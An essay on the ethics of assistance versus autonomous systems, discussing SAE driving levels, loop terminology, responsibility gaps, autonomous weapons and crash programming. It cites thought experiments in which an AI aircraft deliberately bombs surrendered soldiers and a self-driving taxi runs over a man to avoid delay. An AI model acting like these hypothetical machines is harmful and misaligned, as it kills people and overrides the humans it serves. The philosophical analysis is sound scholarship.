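# Assistance Systems and Autonomous Systems: Is the Ethical Difference One of Degree or of Kind?

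## What counts as assistance and what counts as autonomy

The ethics of automation rests in part on a contrast between machines that help a person do a task and machines that do it in the person's place. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers and watches the road, whereas a driverless taxi does all the driving. Bank software can differ in the same way. One program ranks loan applications for an officer, who decides which to accept, and another grants or refuses loans without an officer's oversight. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether there is a moral difference between the two types of system, and about what sort of difference it would be.

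An assistance system, such as cruise control, helps with a task while a person remains in charge of it or must be ready to take over at any moment. A decision-support system, such as the loan-ranking program, is an assistance system that supplies information or a recommendation and leaves the final decision to a person. An autonomous system carries out a task, including the decisions in it, without a person having to approve or watch each step. Automation is a broader term for any case in which a machine does something that a person would otherwise do, however much the machine does.

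Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define autonomy in nearly the same way, as a system's ability to make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. They add that the boundary is not sharp. A mobile robot may plan its own path while a person at a distance chooses the destination, and neither "autonomous" nor "not autonomous" quite fits it. They also separate the level of autonomy from its scope. A vacuum cleaner that schedules its cleaning to avoid disturbing the household, as well as finding its way around a room, has a wider scope than one that can only find its way around. Their scale places "low autonomy" below assistance systems and uses it for simple tasks that a machine does with no human standing by. We therefore can't infer much from a person's absence about how much a machine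 does, or probably about how much is at stake.

"Autonomous" is an unfortunate term here because moral philosophers already used it to describe agents that govern themselves. Friedman and Nissenbaum used this sense in *User Autonomy*, a 1996 workshop paper about the autonomy of people who use computers. They defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions and to follow one's own reasons, desires and goals. A driverless taxi has no autonomy of this sort. A joke from about 2012 illustrates the difference with a truly autonomous car that goes to the beach when its owner tells it to drive to work.

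Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, answers the objection to the word "autonomous" by dividing driving into three layers. Strategic tasks settle where to go and when, tactical tasks are manoeuvres in traffic, and operational tasks are small corrections of steering and speed. Engineers who call a car autonomous mean that it handles the tactical and operational tasks, while the user keeps the strategic ones. This division does not always hold, since he notes that some driverless services may also automate the route, the timing and even the destination, in line with purposes the user has set. But a car that follows someone else's purposes is still far from governing itself. Engineers have also tried to drop the word. Nicols, who presented the standard terms for automated driving in SAE Update (2022), said that "autonomous" had been deprecated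 from the start and was popular because the public used it.

### The driving levels

The most widely used scheme for sorting assistance from autonomy is the one for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) is the current edition of a standard first issued in 2014. It has six levels, most of which can be told apart by who performs the driving task (steering and controlling speed), who monitors the road, and who serves as the fallback, taking over when the system fails or meets conditions outside its design.

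| Level | Example | Steering and speed | Monitoring the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blind-spot warning | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Adaptive cruise control | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Cruise control and lane centring together | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Traffic-jam chauffeur | System, in defined conditions | System | Driver, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
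| 4 | Local driverless taxi | System, in defined conditions | System | System |
| 5 | A taxi that can drive everywhere | System, in all conditions a human could manage | System | System |

The steps between levels change different things, so the numbers 0 to 5 do not measure a single quantity. Up to Level 2, the machine takes over more and more of the physical control. A Level 2 system already steers, brakes and accelerates, so the step to Level 3 changes who must watch, not who has physical control. SAE International's short description of Level 2 requires "continual driver supervision"; at Level 3 a human has to drive only after an alert or an evident malfunction. The step to Level 4 moves the fallback from the human to the system. The step to Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive, without changing anyone's role.

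Guides for the public draw their main line at the same place. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, classes Levels 0 to 2 as "driver support". At these levels the person is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, while from Level 3 the person is not driving, even in the driver's seat. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states the rule briefly: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

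Level 3 remains hard to classify. The car is autonomous for as long as it can handle the driving, since the person in the seat may look away. But that person must still take over when prompted, which is much like the duty that comes with an assistance system. Fernández Llorca describes this as a reversal in which the driver ends up assisting the machine, and he considers Level 3 a transitional stage that is perhaps necessary but not desirable.

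The levels classify individual features, so the same car might offer Level 3 in slow motorway traffic and Level 2 everywhere else. A feature's brand name is not a reliable guide to its level. Tesla, for example, has sold a Level 2 system as "Full Self-Driving".

The levels also describe what the design requires of people, which may differ from what people do. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on "still has the role of driver" while neglecting it. The standard leaves out automatic emergency braking for a related reason. The driver may have no control while the brake acts, but the intervention is momentary and the driver's role is the same afterwards. PAVE accordingly lists the feature at Level 0. Because SAE sorts features by the lasting division of labour, a machine can act entirely by itself for an instant and still count as support.

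People also remain involved at the highest levels of automation. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium on automated vehicles, published guidance in August on training the remote assistants who support Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. These assistants differ from remote drivers, who drive the car over a data link. Fernández Llorca argues that a remote driver should be treated the same as a driver sitting in the car, and that remote driving therefore does not make a car any more automated. "Driverless" means that nobody on board has to drive, though humans can still take part in the service.

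### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms, which applies to machines of every sort, describes the human role in the loop. The loop is the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, like a loan officer who reads a ranked list and signs each approval. A person is on the loop if they may intervene, like the driver of a Level 2 car, who does not approve each movement of the wheel. Humans are out of the loop if nobody takes part once the system is running, as when a passenger rides in a driverless taxi.

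These terms and the SAE levels divide the cases slightly differently. "On the loop" means that a person can intervene, whereas the step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes whether the person has to monitor the system. Drivers at both levels can take the wheel at any time, so both are on the loop, even though the main division in the SAE scheme runs between them. Fisher and colleagues make the same distinction in their own scale. Under "partial autonomy" the operator has to keep monitoring and be ready to step in immediately, while under "conditional autonomy" the operator can safely turn away and need only respond to a request. The phrase "a human on the loop" therefore leaves open whether the supervisor has a duty to watch or is only able to intervene.

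### How the ethical question changed

Much of the early ethical work concerned computers that advise and assist. In "Human Agency and Responsible Computing" (1992), Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn compared human agency with whatever agency a machine might have. They held that people can bear moral responsibility and computers cannot, and they worried about designs that leave users feeling less responsible than they are. In the same decade, Nissenbaum argued that when many people have a hand in a program, and its users can blame the computer, it becomes hard to find anyone who will answer for the harm. These problems can arise even with a program that only makes recommendations, if the person who receives them stops treating the decision as their own.

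Driverless cars moved the discussion toward autonomous systems. Many writers began with a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to let die. A group of people blocks the road, the car is too fast to stop, and it can spare them only by swerving into a bystander or, in another version, into a wall that kills the passenger. A driver would face this dilemma in the moment, but without a driver somebody has to settle it in advance, in software, so the puzzle is almost by definition about autonomous systems. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein et al., 2018) called this way of posing the problem "grossly misleading". It argues that engineers face choices with better and worse answers, such as whether to fit a cheaper sensor that detects less in the rain. The sensor example applies to assistance systems too, though there a driver can at least take over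 when the sensor fails. Debates over weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval also drew attention to autonomous systems.

The question now is usually what happens to human responsibility as machines do more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* frames it as whether people can or should still be held responsible for technologies that behave "increasingly autonomously". It describes some philosophers who respond by reconsidering what a moral agent is and others who rethink the concept of responsibility.

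### Degree, kind and three different lines

Here, two systems differ in kind when one has a morally relevant feature that the other lacks, and in degree when both have the same morally relevant features in different amounts. Consider one program that ranks loan applicants for an officer and another that grants loans itself. If the morally relevant feature is how strongly a program influences who gets a loan, the two differ in degree, because a ranking already influences the officer. If it is whether a person made the decision, they seem to differ in kind. Much of the dispute is about which feature to pick.

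Neither sharp categories nor blurred boundaries in the technology settle whether the ethical difference is one of degree or of kind. FAME's *SAE taxonomy of driving automation* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, describes the levels as "discrete and mutually exclusive". This does not establish a difference of kind, because a continuous scale can be divided into mutually exclusive categories, as when examination marks are divided into pass and fail. A difference of kind can also have a blurred boundary. Sleeping and waking are different states, even though nobody can name the exact moment at which a person falls asleep.

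Where the technical line between assistance and autonomy lies is a separate question from where the legal line lies, and from whether either line marks a moral difference. SAE's engineers claimed only to draw the technical line. In *Automated driving*, an early summary of SAE's levels, the engineers called them "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". They still hoped that lawyers would find the levels useful. SAE International (2021), in the previous edition under the same title, gave questions about the scope of laws and regulations as one reason for having levels.

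A crash in China shows the difference between the technical, legal and moral questions. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that in October 2025 a Changan car in an assisted-driving mode hit a stalled semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Technically the case is simple, because the feature was assistance and the driver therefore still had the role of driver. The legal line came later, in 2026, when China's industry ministry issued separate mandatory standards for Level 2 assistance and for Level 3 and 4 driving. Under these standards, carmakers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. Before that, carmakers often escaped blame by arguing that the feature was merely an assistant and the driver had not paid attention.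 The investigators of the Jiangxi crash named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. But companies had advertised "L2.9 smart driving", and whether the driver alone deserved the blame is a moral question that cannot be settled by the automation level or the law.

Fernández Llorca writes that humans are fully responsible at Levels 1 and 2, share responsibility at Level 3 and have none at Levels 4 and 5. That may be a sensible policy, but it follows from the levels, which assign tasks, only if responsibility always moves with the task. That premise is a large part of what the parties dispute.

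There are four main positions on whether the difference is one of degree or of kind. The first is that it is one of kind, because an autonomous system makes decisions that no person makes and so can open a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility. The second is that it is one of degree, because human involvement shrinks by small steps (ten of them, on one well-known scale of automation) and no single step introduces a new moral feature. The third is that people draw the line themselves by assigning duties to watch, to take over and to pay, as legislators do when they write a legal test for self-driving. The fourth is that what matters is whether a person controls the outcome and can take responsibility for the decision, not whether the system is labelled assistive or autonomous.

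## The case that autonomy is a difference of kind

To show that autonomy is a difference of kind, one has to identify something that changes completely when a machine takes over a decision. Philosophers have proposed three such changes: there may be nobody to hold responsible for a harm, a decision that calls for a moral reason may be made without one, and somebody may have to decide in advance what a driver would have decided in the moment. Most of the texts are about weapons, where a wrongful death shows most clearly what may be missing, but many of their premises would also apply to civilian machines.

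### Nobody to hold responsible

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary rule for machines, which ties responsibility to control. A person has the required control if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer transfers this control to the operator through a manual that lists what the device will do in normal use. Matthias applies the rule even to a candle, whose manual is common knowledge. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, since nobody who lights a candle expects that.

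Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift system that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the software had changed its own parameters to suit the traffic in the building. Even a proof that average waiting times will eventually fall would not have made this delay predictable. The error also does not show that somebody programmed the lift badly, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

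Some accidents are already nobody's fault, even with a person at the controls. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, Matthias thinks that nobody is to blame and that society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common. He writes that the programmer's loss of control is "not sudden but gradual". People can read and correct the rules in an older expert system, but they can only infer what a neural network has learned from how it behaves, and a network that keeps learning may have changed by the time they finish testing it. A gradual loss can still end in a difference of kind, as falling asleep does, but Matthias does not say at what point a person has too little control to be responsible.

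He also says little about whether the machine could be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that it could not. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but these could not justify the bombing. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try in the pilot's place.

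The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

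Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons of his day, including missiles that guide themselves to a target. He thinks it becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what the machine does.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible means treating them as deserving praise or blame, and so reward or punishment. On Sparrow's view, punishment has to cause suffering, and the suffering must be real enough that we would owe the machine compensation if it turned out to be innocent. He expects no machine to meet this condition in the foreseeable future. A machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers, because the machines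 would be our soldiers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument.

Put together, the argument from responsibility runs as follows.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. When a machine chooses its actions in ways that nobody can predict, neither its makers nor its users have enough control.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
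4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that it does.

Sparrow adds the premise that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be responsible for the deaths. Killing without such responsibility, he argues, treats the enemy "like vermin" and leaves grieving relatives with no answer about who did the killing and why. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes this typical. An army could always name an officer to take the blame, but it would risk punishing him for something he did not control.

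Sparrow uses "autonomous" to mean self-governing, rather than in the engineers' sense, and he holds that nobody else can be responsible for what a self-governing agent does. The second premise is therefore nearly true by definition for his imagined aircraft, but it doesn't follow that it is true of a driverless taxi, which has no ends of its own.

It may also seem odd that a machine could be independent enough to excuse its commander and still not be responsible itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, contends that Sparrow's argument presupposes something incoherent. Sparrow, however, argues that child soldiers are already in this position. They make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they don't understand the morality of what they do well enough to deserve punishment. He sees a region between simple tools and full moral agents,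 "fuzzy at both the upper and lower ends", and expects autonomous weapons to enter it and stay there.

### Whether the gap is real

Some apparent responsibility gaps are only difficulties in working out who did what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's designers had made mistakes. It is hard to say how much blame each person deserves, but several deserve some. A true responsibility gap would remain even if investigators knew exactly what everyone had done. Large teams build and run driverless cars and loan software, so many of the harms from these systems probably resemble the ferry disaster.

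The chapter also argues that a person can be responsible for harm without having control. Its main example is a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car when it hit the cyclist, but most people would hold him responsible because he knew of the risk and decided to drive. The chapter therefore keeps three conditions for responsibility: playing a causal role in the harm, being able to weigh and decide, and knowing the relevant facts, including facts one ought to know. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can foresee that it may kill civilians, and the occupant of a self-driving car can foresee that it may hit a cyclist. On this view, both would be responsible, even though neither can predict when or where the harm will happen.

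This works better for the commander than for the occupant. The epileptic driver exposes other people to an unusual danger, and he could have stayed off the road. Someone who takes a driverless taxi that crashes less often than human drivers do exposes nobody to unusual danger. She knows that the taxi might hit a cyclist, but a bus passenger knows the same about the bus, and nobody blames bus passengers for crashes. So foreseeing a risk and going ahead can't be enough for blame, at least when taking the risk was reasonable.

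Matthias could also accept the verdict on the epileptic driver. He grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what a lift does on a particular day. Somebody can usually be held responsible for the decision to take a risk, but the epilepsy case doesn't show that anyone did wrong in this particular killing.

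The two sides even disagree about child soldiers. Sparrow thinks that when a child soldier kills civilians, the commander's lack of control makes his responsibility doubtful. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* assumes that most of us would blame the officer who gave the child a weapon. The chapter seems right about the officer. But putting a child into combat is already a serious wrong, whatever the child goes on to do, and this may be why we blame the officer so readily. The question at issue is whether deploying an autonomous weapon is wrong in the same way, and the example cannot settle that. Schieman agrees with the chapter about weapons, arguing that our moral understanding of war already determines who is to blame when a machine wrongfully kills someone.

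The chapter leaves open the possibility of a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen a harm and nobody ought to have. Porter's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, concentrates on unforeseen harms for this reason. How many cases this covers depends on how specifically one describes the harm. It is easy to foresee that a car may hit someone, but it may not be easy to foresee that it will mistake a particular cyclist for a shadow.

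Sven Nyholm challenged the premise about control in a different way in 2018. He accepted that driverless cars and military robots act in a fairly sophisticated sense, but denied that they act independently. People start, supervise and manage them, so he described their activity as a collaboration in which humans have authority and bear the responsibility. This fits many existing services. A taxi company, for example, chooses where its driverless cars operate and withdraws them when they perform badly. But such supervision covers the whole fleet over months, and a car may still make a manoeuvre that nobody foresaw or could have stopped. If fleet supervision is enough for responsibility, an autonomous system supervised by a competent company leaves no responsibility gap, and in this respect it does not differ in kind from an assistance system.

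Someone could also fill the gap by volunteering. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for every action in a war, and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the robots do. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint that punishing the officer would be unfair, since the officer would have agreed to it. It is less clear that agreement can create blame. A father can pay his son's fine without having broken the law, and relatives who want to know who wronged the dead may not be satisfied with an officer who only agreed to take responsibility.

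The machine might be blameworthy after all. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) compares a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Travis, the driver, cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night and runs him over, because stopping would cause a delay and nobody will find out. Tesber, the self-driving taxi, has the same goal, registers the same facts and does the same thing. Travis is blameworthy because his conduct shows indifference to the man's life. The paper argues that Tesber's conduct can also be explained by a lack of any desire to do right, and that Tesber is therefore blameworthy too, in the attributability sense. Blaming an agent in this sense means judging it badly and disapproving of what it did. It does not imply that the agent deserves punishment or has to justify itself.

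Altehenger and colleagues admit that this leaves the gap open if the debate is about whom to punish, which is Sparrow's concern. Their comparison of Tesber with Travis also works only if the taxi's programmed goal counts as something it wants, because we don't disapprove of a falling rock, which has no desire to do right either.

Even if there is a responsibility gap, it may not matter much. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two purposes of holding people responsible. One is to prevent the harm from happening again, which a programmer can often do by repairing the system. The other is to affirm the victim's worth, and the chapter suggests that a funeral can do this without anyone to blame. The point about prevention is strong. But relatives don't learn from a funeral who decided that this person should die, or why, and Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know both.

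### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would still hold if the technology improved. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), an essay by the philosopher John Danaher, reports their complaint that existing objections were contingent on shortcomings that engineers might one day remove. In a 2015 paper, the three philosophers offered two objections of their own.

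One argument is that nobody can turn moral judgement into a list of rules, so machines that can only follow rules cannot make moral judgements. The Gradient criticises this argument for relying on an outdated picture of artificial intelligence. Machines that learn from examples don't need a programmer to write down every rule. Matthias pointed out in 2004 that neural networks can learn distinctions that their trainers cannot put into an algorithm. A network might therefore learn moral judgement even if nobody can write down the rules, though Matthias's point does not show that it can.

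The other objection would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a critical reply in the journal Res Publica, summarises it as the claim that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if their moral decisions were as good as ours, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
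2. A machine cannot act for the right reasons, because it cannot act for reasons at all.
3. Therefore there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even if it chooses the same targets that a good soldier would choose.

Purves and his colleagues illustrate the first premise with a racist who goes to war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and kills only lawful targets, but most of us would still think it wrong to rely on him. In their view, a machine resembles a soldier with no moral feelings, who follows the rules without seeing the point of them. The objection is pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against using the machine but other considerations can outweigh it. If the machine made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do, deploying it might be right overall.

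The second premise is hard to combine with Sparrow's argument, so a defender of the difference of kind can use either argument but probably not both about the same machine. Sparrow supposes that an autonomous weapon acts on reasons that depend on its own states, which work like beliefs, desires and values. Purves and his colleagues deny that a machine has any such attitudes. If they are right, the weapon looks more like a complicated artillery shell than a disobedient soldier, and it is easier to hold the commander responsible. If Sparrow is right, someone would have to show why the weapon's reasons could never be good ones.

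*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that machines have no reasons, but argues that this may count in their favor. Real soldiers often act from fear, revenge or hatred, so a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason may be preferable to troops who will probably, though not certainly, act for the right ones. Only ideal troops would clearly be better in this respect, and even then the lives that machines save might matter more. A racist soldier is objectionable because he has a terrible reason, and it's not obvious that having no reason is as bad.

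The right reasons might also be the commander's. A decision is derivative if it carries out a choice that a person has already made, and so rests on that person's reasons, and original if it settles something that no person has settled. A missile that finds its own way to a particular radar station makes only derivative decisions about whom to attack. One of Sparrow's examples, a small turbine-powered munition, is harder to classify. The US Air Force designed it to search an area of 33 square miles for air defences, missiles and armoured vehicles, pick a target and choose how to configure its warhead. The commander has decided that armoured vehicles in the area should be destroyed, but no person has decided to attack this particular vehicle and the people inside it.

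*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses the reasons for which commanders deploy it, and finds no reason there to prefer human troops. Original decisions don't always go with autonomy, and this point is more useful for the present question. A bank program that refuses every applicant below a fixed income acts without an officer's approval, but its decisions derive entirely from the person who set that income. A program that only ranks applicants leaves the final decision to the officer, but it may have found a pattern in old loans that nobody at the bank knows about, so the judgement about who is a good risk may still be original to the program.

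Purves and Jenkins, who helped develop the right-reasons argument, have also questioned how far autonomous weapons differ from other weapons. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually allow, but argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, replied that this distinction is illusory. The later *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, asked whether the moral concerns about autonomous weapons differ from those about long-distance weapons that humans guide. It emphasized that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life. A cruise missile can't either, but the person who picks its target does, or at least could.

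The argument is weaker outside war. Most people welcome the idea of driverless cars, and Purves and his colleagues recognize that their objection might apply to these cars too. The best reply is probably that a car is meant for transport, and nobody asks it to decide who should die. But people have worried that a car would have to decide this in one situation, when a crash is unavoidable.

### Choosing before the crash

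Scheutz and Malle pose a version of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car must hit a pedestrian, endanger its passenger or turn into oncoming traffic. Such puzzles show a contrast with ordinary driving that gives a third argument for a difference of kind, even if they poorly represent engineers' work.

1. In an unavoidable crash, a person at the wheel has no time to deliberate, and we judge what she does as a reaction.
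2. Nobody reacts in this way in a driverless car. People decide beforehand, with time to think, how every car of that model will respond.
3. A considered policy has to meet moral demands that we do not place on a reaction.
4. Therefore driverless cars raise a moral question that assisted driving does not.

Nyholm and Jilles Smids stressed the second premise in 2016, when they compared crash software with the trolley problem. In the trolley problem, one person faces a single choice and knows what will follow, whereas several parties plan crash software for many possible crashes and have to weigh uncertain risks. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving looked for rules for such planning, rules that no one would think of giving to a driver with half a second to act. It concluded that no programmed choice between one life and another can be beyond ethical question. It ruled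 out selecting victims by personal features such as age or sex, but allowed that a general aim of reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable.

Francis and Karhu, in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, support the third premise. They reject the view that we should program a machine to do whatever a person ought to do in the same circumstances. One of their reasons is that people can know in advance how a machine will behave and may act differently as a result. If everyone knew that a certain car would never swerve into oncoming traffic to avoid a pedestrian who runs into the road, some pedestrians might take more care. A driver's split-second reaction has no such effect, because nobody knows about it beforehand. Francis and Karhu conclude that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person to do.

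Automatic emergency braking is a problem for this argument. It is an assistance feature, at Level 0 on the SAE scale, and its engineers also decide before the crash. They choose how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the system brakes. With a low threshold, the system will spare more pedestrians, but it will also brake for shadows and plastic bags, and a car behind may hit it. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more pedestrians injured. The engineers are trading risks to pedestrians against risks to people in cars, and they have as much time to think as the engineers of a driverless taxi. Their choice also applies to every car of the model, so the second and third premises fit an assistance system quite well.

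One reply is that a driver is still there and can often override the brake. But the brake is designed for the moment when the driver has failed to respond, so an override is unlikely. A more promising reply is that emergency braking only prevents a collision or makes it less severe, without steering the car away from one person and toward another. Selecting a victim does seem morally different from failing to save one. But then the morally important difference is whether the machine can redirect harm from one person to another. A slow driverless shuttle that can only brake could not do that. A steering aid that swerved around obstacles could, even with an attentive driver at the wheel.

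The argument is also in tension with the one about responsibility. Matthias says that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, whereas Francis and Karhu rely on people knowing how it will behave. Both can be right if they mean different things. Engineers may decide how much weight a car gives to pedestrians and passengers without being able to predict what it will do on a particular wet street. But if they chose those weights, they can be held responsible for them, so the responsibility gap can be smaller when people choose more of the car's conduct in advance.

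### What would put the line at autonomy

The argument from responsibility separates assistance from autonomy only if a person's approval is enough to make that person responsible. Matthias seems to think that it sometimes is. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in poor rural areas. He says there would be no responsibility gap if an experienced doctor checked each diagnosis and took responsibility for it, but the program is meant for places where no such doctor is available. But he also says that nobody can properly supervise a machine that has better information than its operator, and he includes car navigation computers among such machines. A navigation computer is a decision-support system. The driver makes every turn herself, but she may have no way of knowing that the advice is bad.

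Sparrow faces the same difficulty. He writes that requiring human approval of every lethal decision would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but he doubts that the requirement would last, because combat is getting faster, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and a weapon that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, and if he acts on a wrong label, it is again unclear whom to blame. So the argument works only if people who approve a machine's proposals usually know enough to judge them. It also requires that unpredictability come with autonomy, which is doubtful, since a driverless shuttle can follow fixed rules and an advisory program can keep learning.

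The argument from moral reasons needs something similar. An operator who approves a strike only because a screen recommends it contributes little moral reasoning to the decision. The argument therefore separates assistance from autonomy only if the operator considers for himself why this target may be attacked. Even then, it covers only decisions to kill, and perhaps other decisions that we owe it to people to make for good reasons, such as whether to imprison them. It doesn't apply to autonomous systems that make no such decisions, such as one that runs lifts.

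The argument from choice in advance works only if engineers face a choice with autonomous systems that they never face with assistance systems. Engineers already set the trade-off between false alarms and missed pedestrians for emergency braking, which is an assistance system, so that choice doesn't qualify. Choosing who will be hit comes closer, but it would no longer be unique to autonomous systems if engineers built the same ability into a car that still has a driver.

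## The case that autonomy is a difference of degree

Emergency brakes, navigation computers and loan-ranking programs already share features that philosophers have used to set autonomous systems apart, as we would expect if autonomy came in degrees. Vincent Müller defends a similar view in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020, since revised). He writes that autonomy in the engineers' sense is "relative and gradual", meaning that a machine is autonomous to some degree with respect to human control.

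Technical autonomy is relative because it is always independence from someone. A robot lawnmower may be out of the gardener's control while its manufacturer can still stop it over the internet. Technical autonomy is also a matter of degree, because the gardener may follow the mower around the lawn, glance at it from the kitchen or go away for a week.

Müller concludes that a system can have some technical autonomy without raising any question of responsibility, because autonomy is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. The lawnmower seems to fit, since nobody asks whether it is to blame for damaging a flower bed. But this reasoning shows only that the machine need not be responsible, which Matthias and Sparrow accept as a premise of their worry about a responsibility gap.

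In the handbook chapter *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) points out that we do not assume somebody is responsible for every event. He suggests that the real issue may be how risk is distributed, which includes who is exposed to a danger, who benefits from it and who makes the decisions. In the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he asked whether autonomous robots force us to change our concepts or only require technical adjustments. In the revised version he takes more of a side, saying that the issue is "mainly one of risk and misuse". A difference of degree follows fairly naturally from this, because risk is a quantity. Müller still leaves open whether AI really challenges the way we allocate responsibility or only causes temporary confusion.

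The revised entry also says that higher autonomy implies higher risk, which can't be true in general. A driverless shuttle at walking pace is probably less dangerous than a car on a motorway with cruise control. The same entry mentions the hope that autonomous vehicles will reduce the roughly one million deaths a year that human driving causes. So risk may well come in degrees without always rising with autonomy. If so, we can infer little about a system's risk from its degree of autonomy.

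Müller's claim uses "autonomy" in the descriptive sense, which *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics* (Funk and Coeckelbergh, 2019) contrasts with the normative sense. The claim therefore leaves open whether our moral judgement should change smoothly, suddenly or not at all as technical autonomy increases.

*Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) cites Müller for the claim that autonomy comes in degrees and suggests what the degrees could be. The least autonomous systems pursue goals set by somebody else in a simplified environment specified beforehand. More autonomous systems cope with unfamiliar environments, choose among several goals that people have given them, or develop new goals. The most autonomous systems resolve conflicts among their own motives by changing their goals. A driverless taxi copes with an unfamiliar environment but gets its destination from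 the passenger, so it is far from the top of this scale. Sparrow's disobedient aircraft would be much closer, which helps to explain why his argument is so hard to apply to taxis. But the step from choosing among given goals to forming new ones looks much larger than the others, because systems below it get all their goals from people.

### The ten-step scale

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater engineering. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot to do their work unaided. The practical option was a remote-controlled vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms, and a computer that took over part of the operator's job. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators control such vehicles at different degrees of automation. They set out a ten-step scale that runs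 from the computer giving no help to the human having no say.

Most people now use the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases that wording and adds a column on what happens if the person does nothing.

| Step | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
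| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
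| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer acts |

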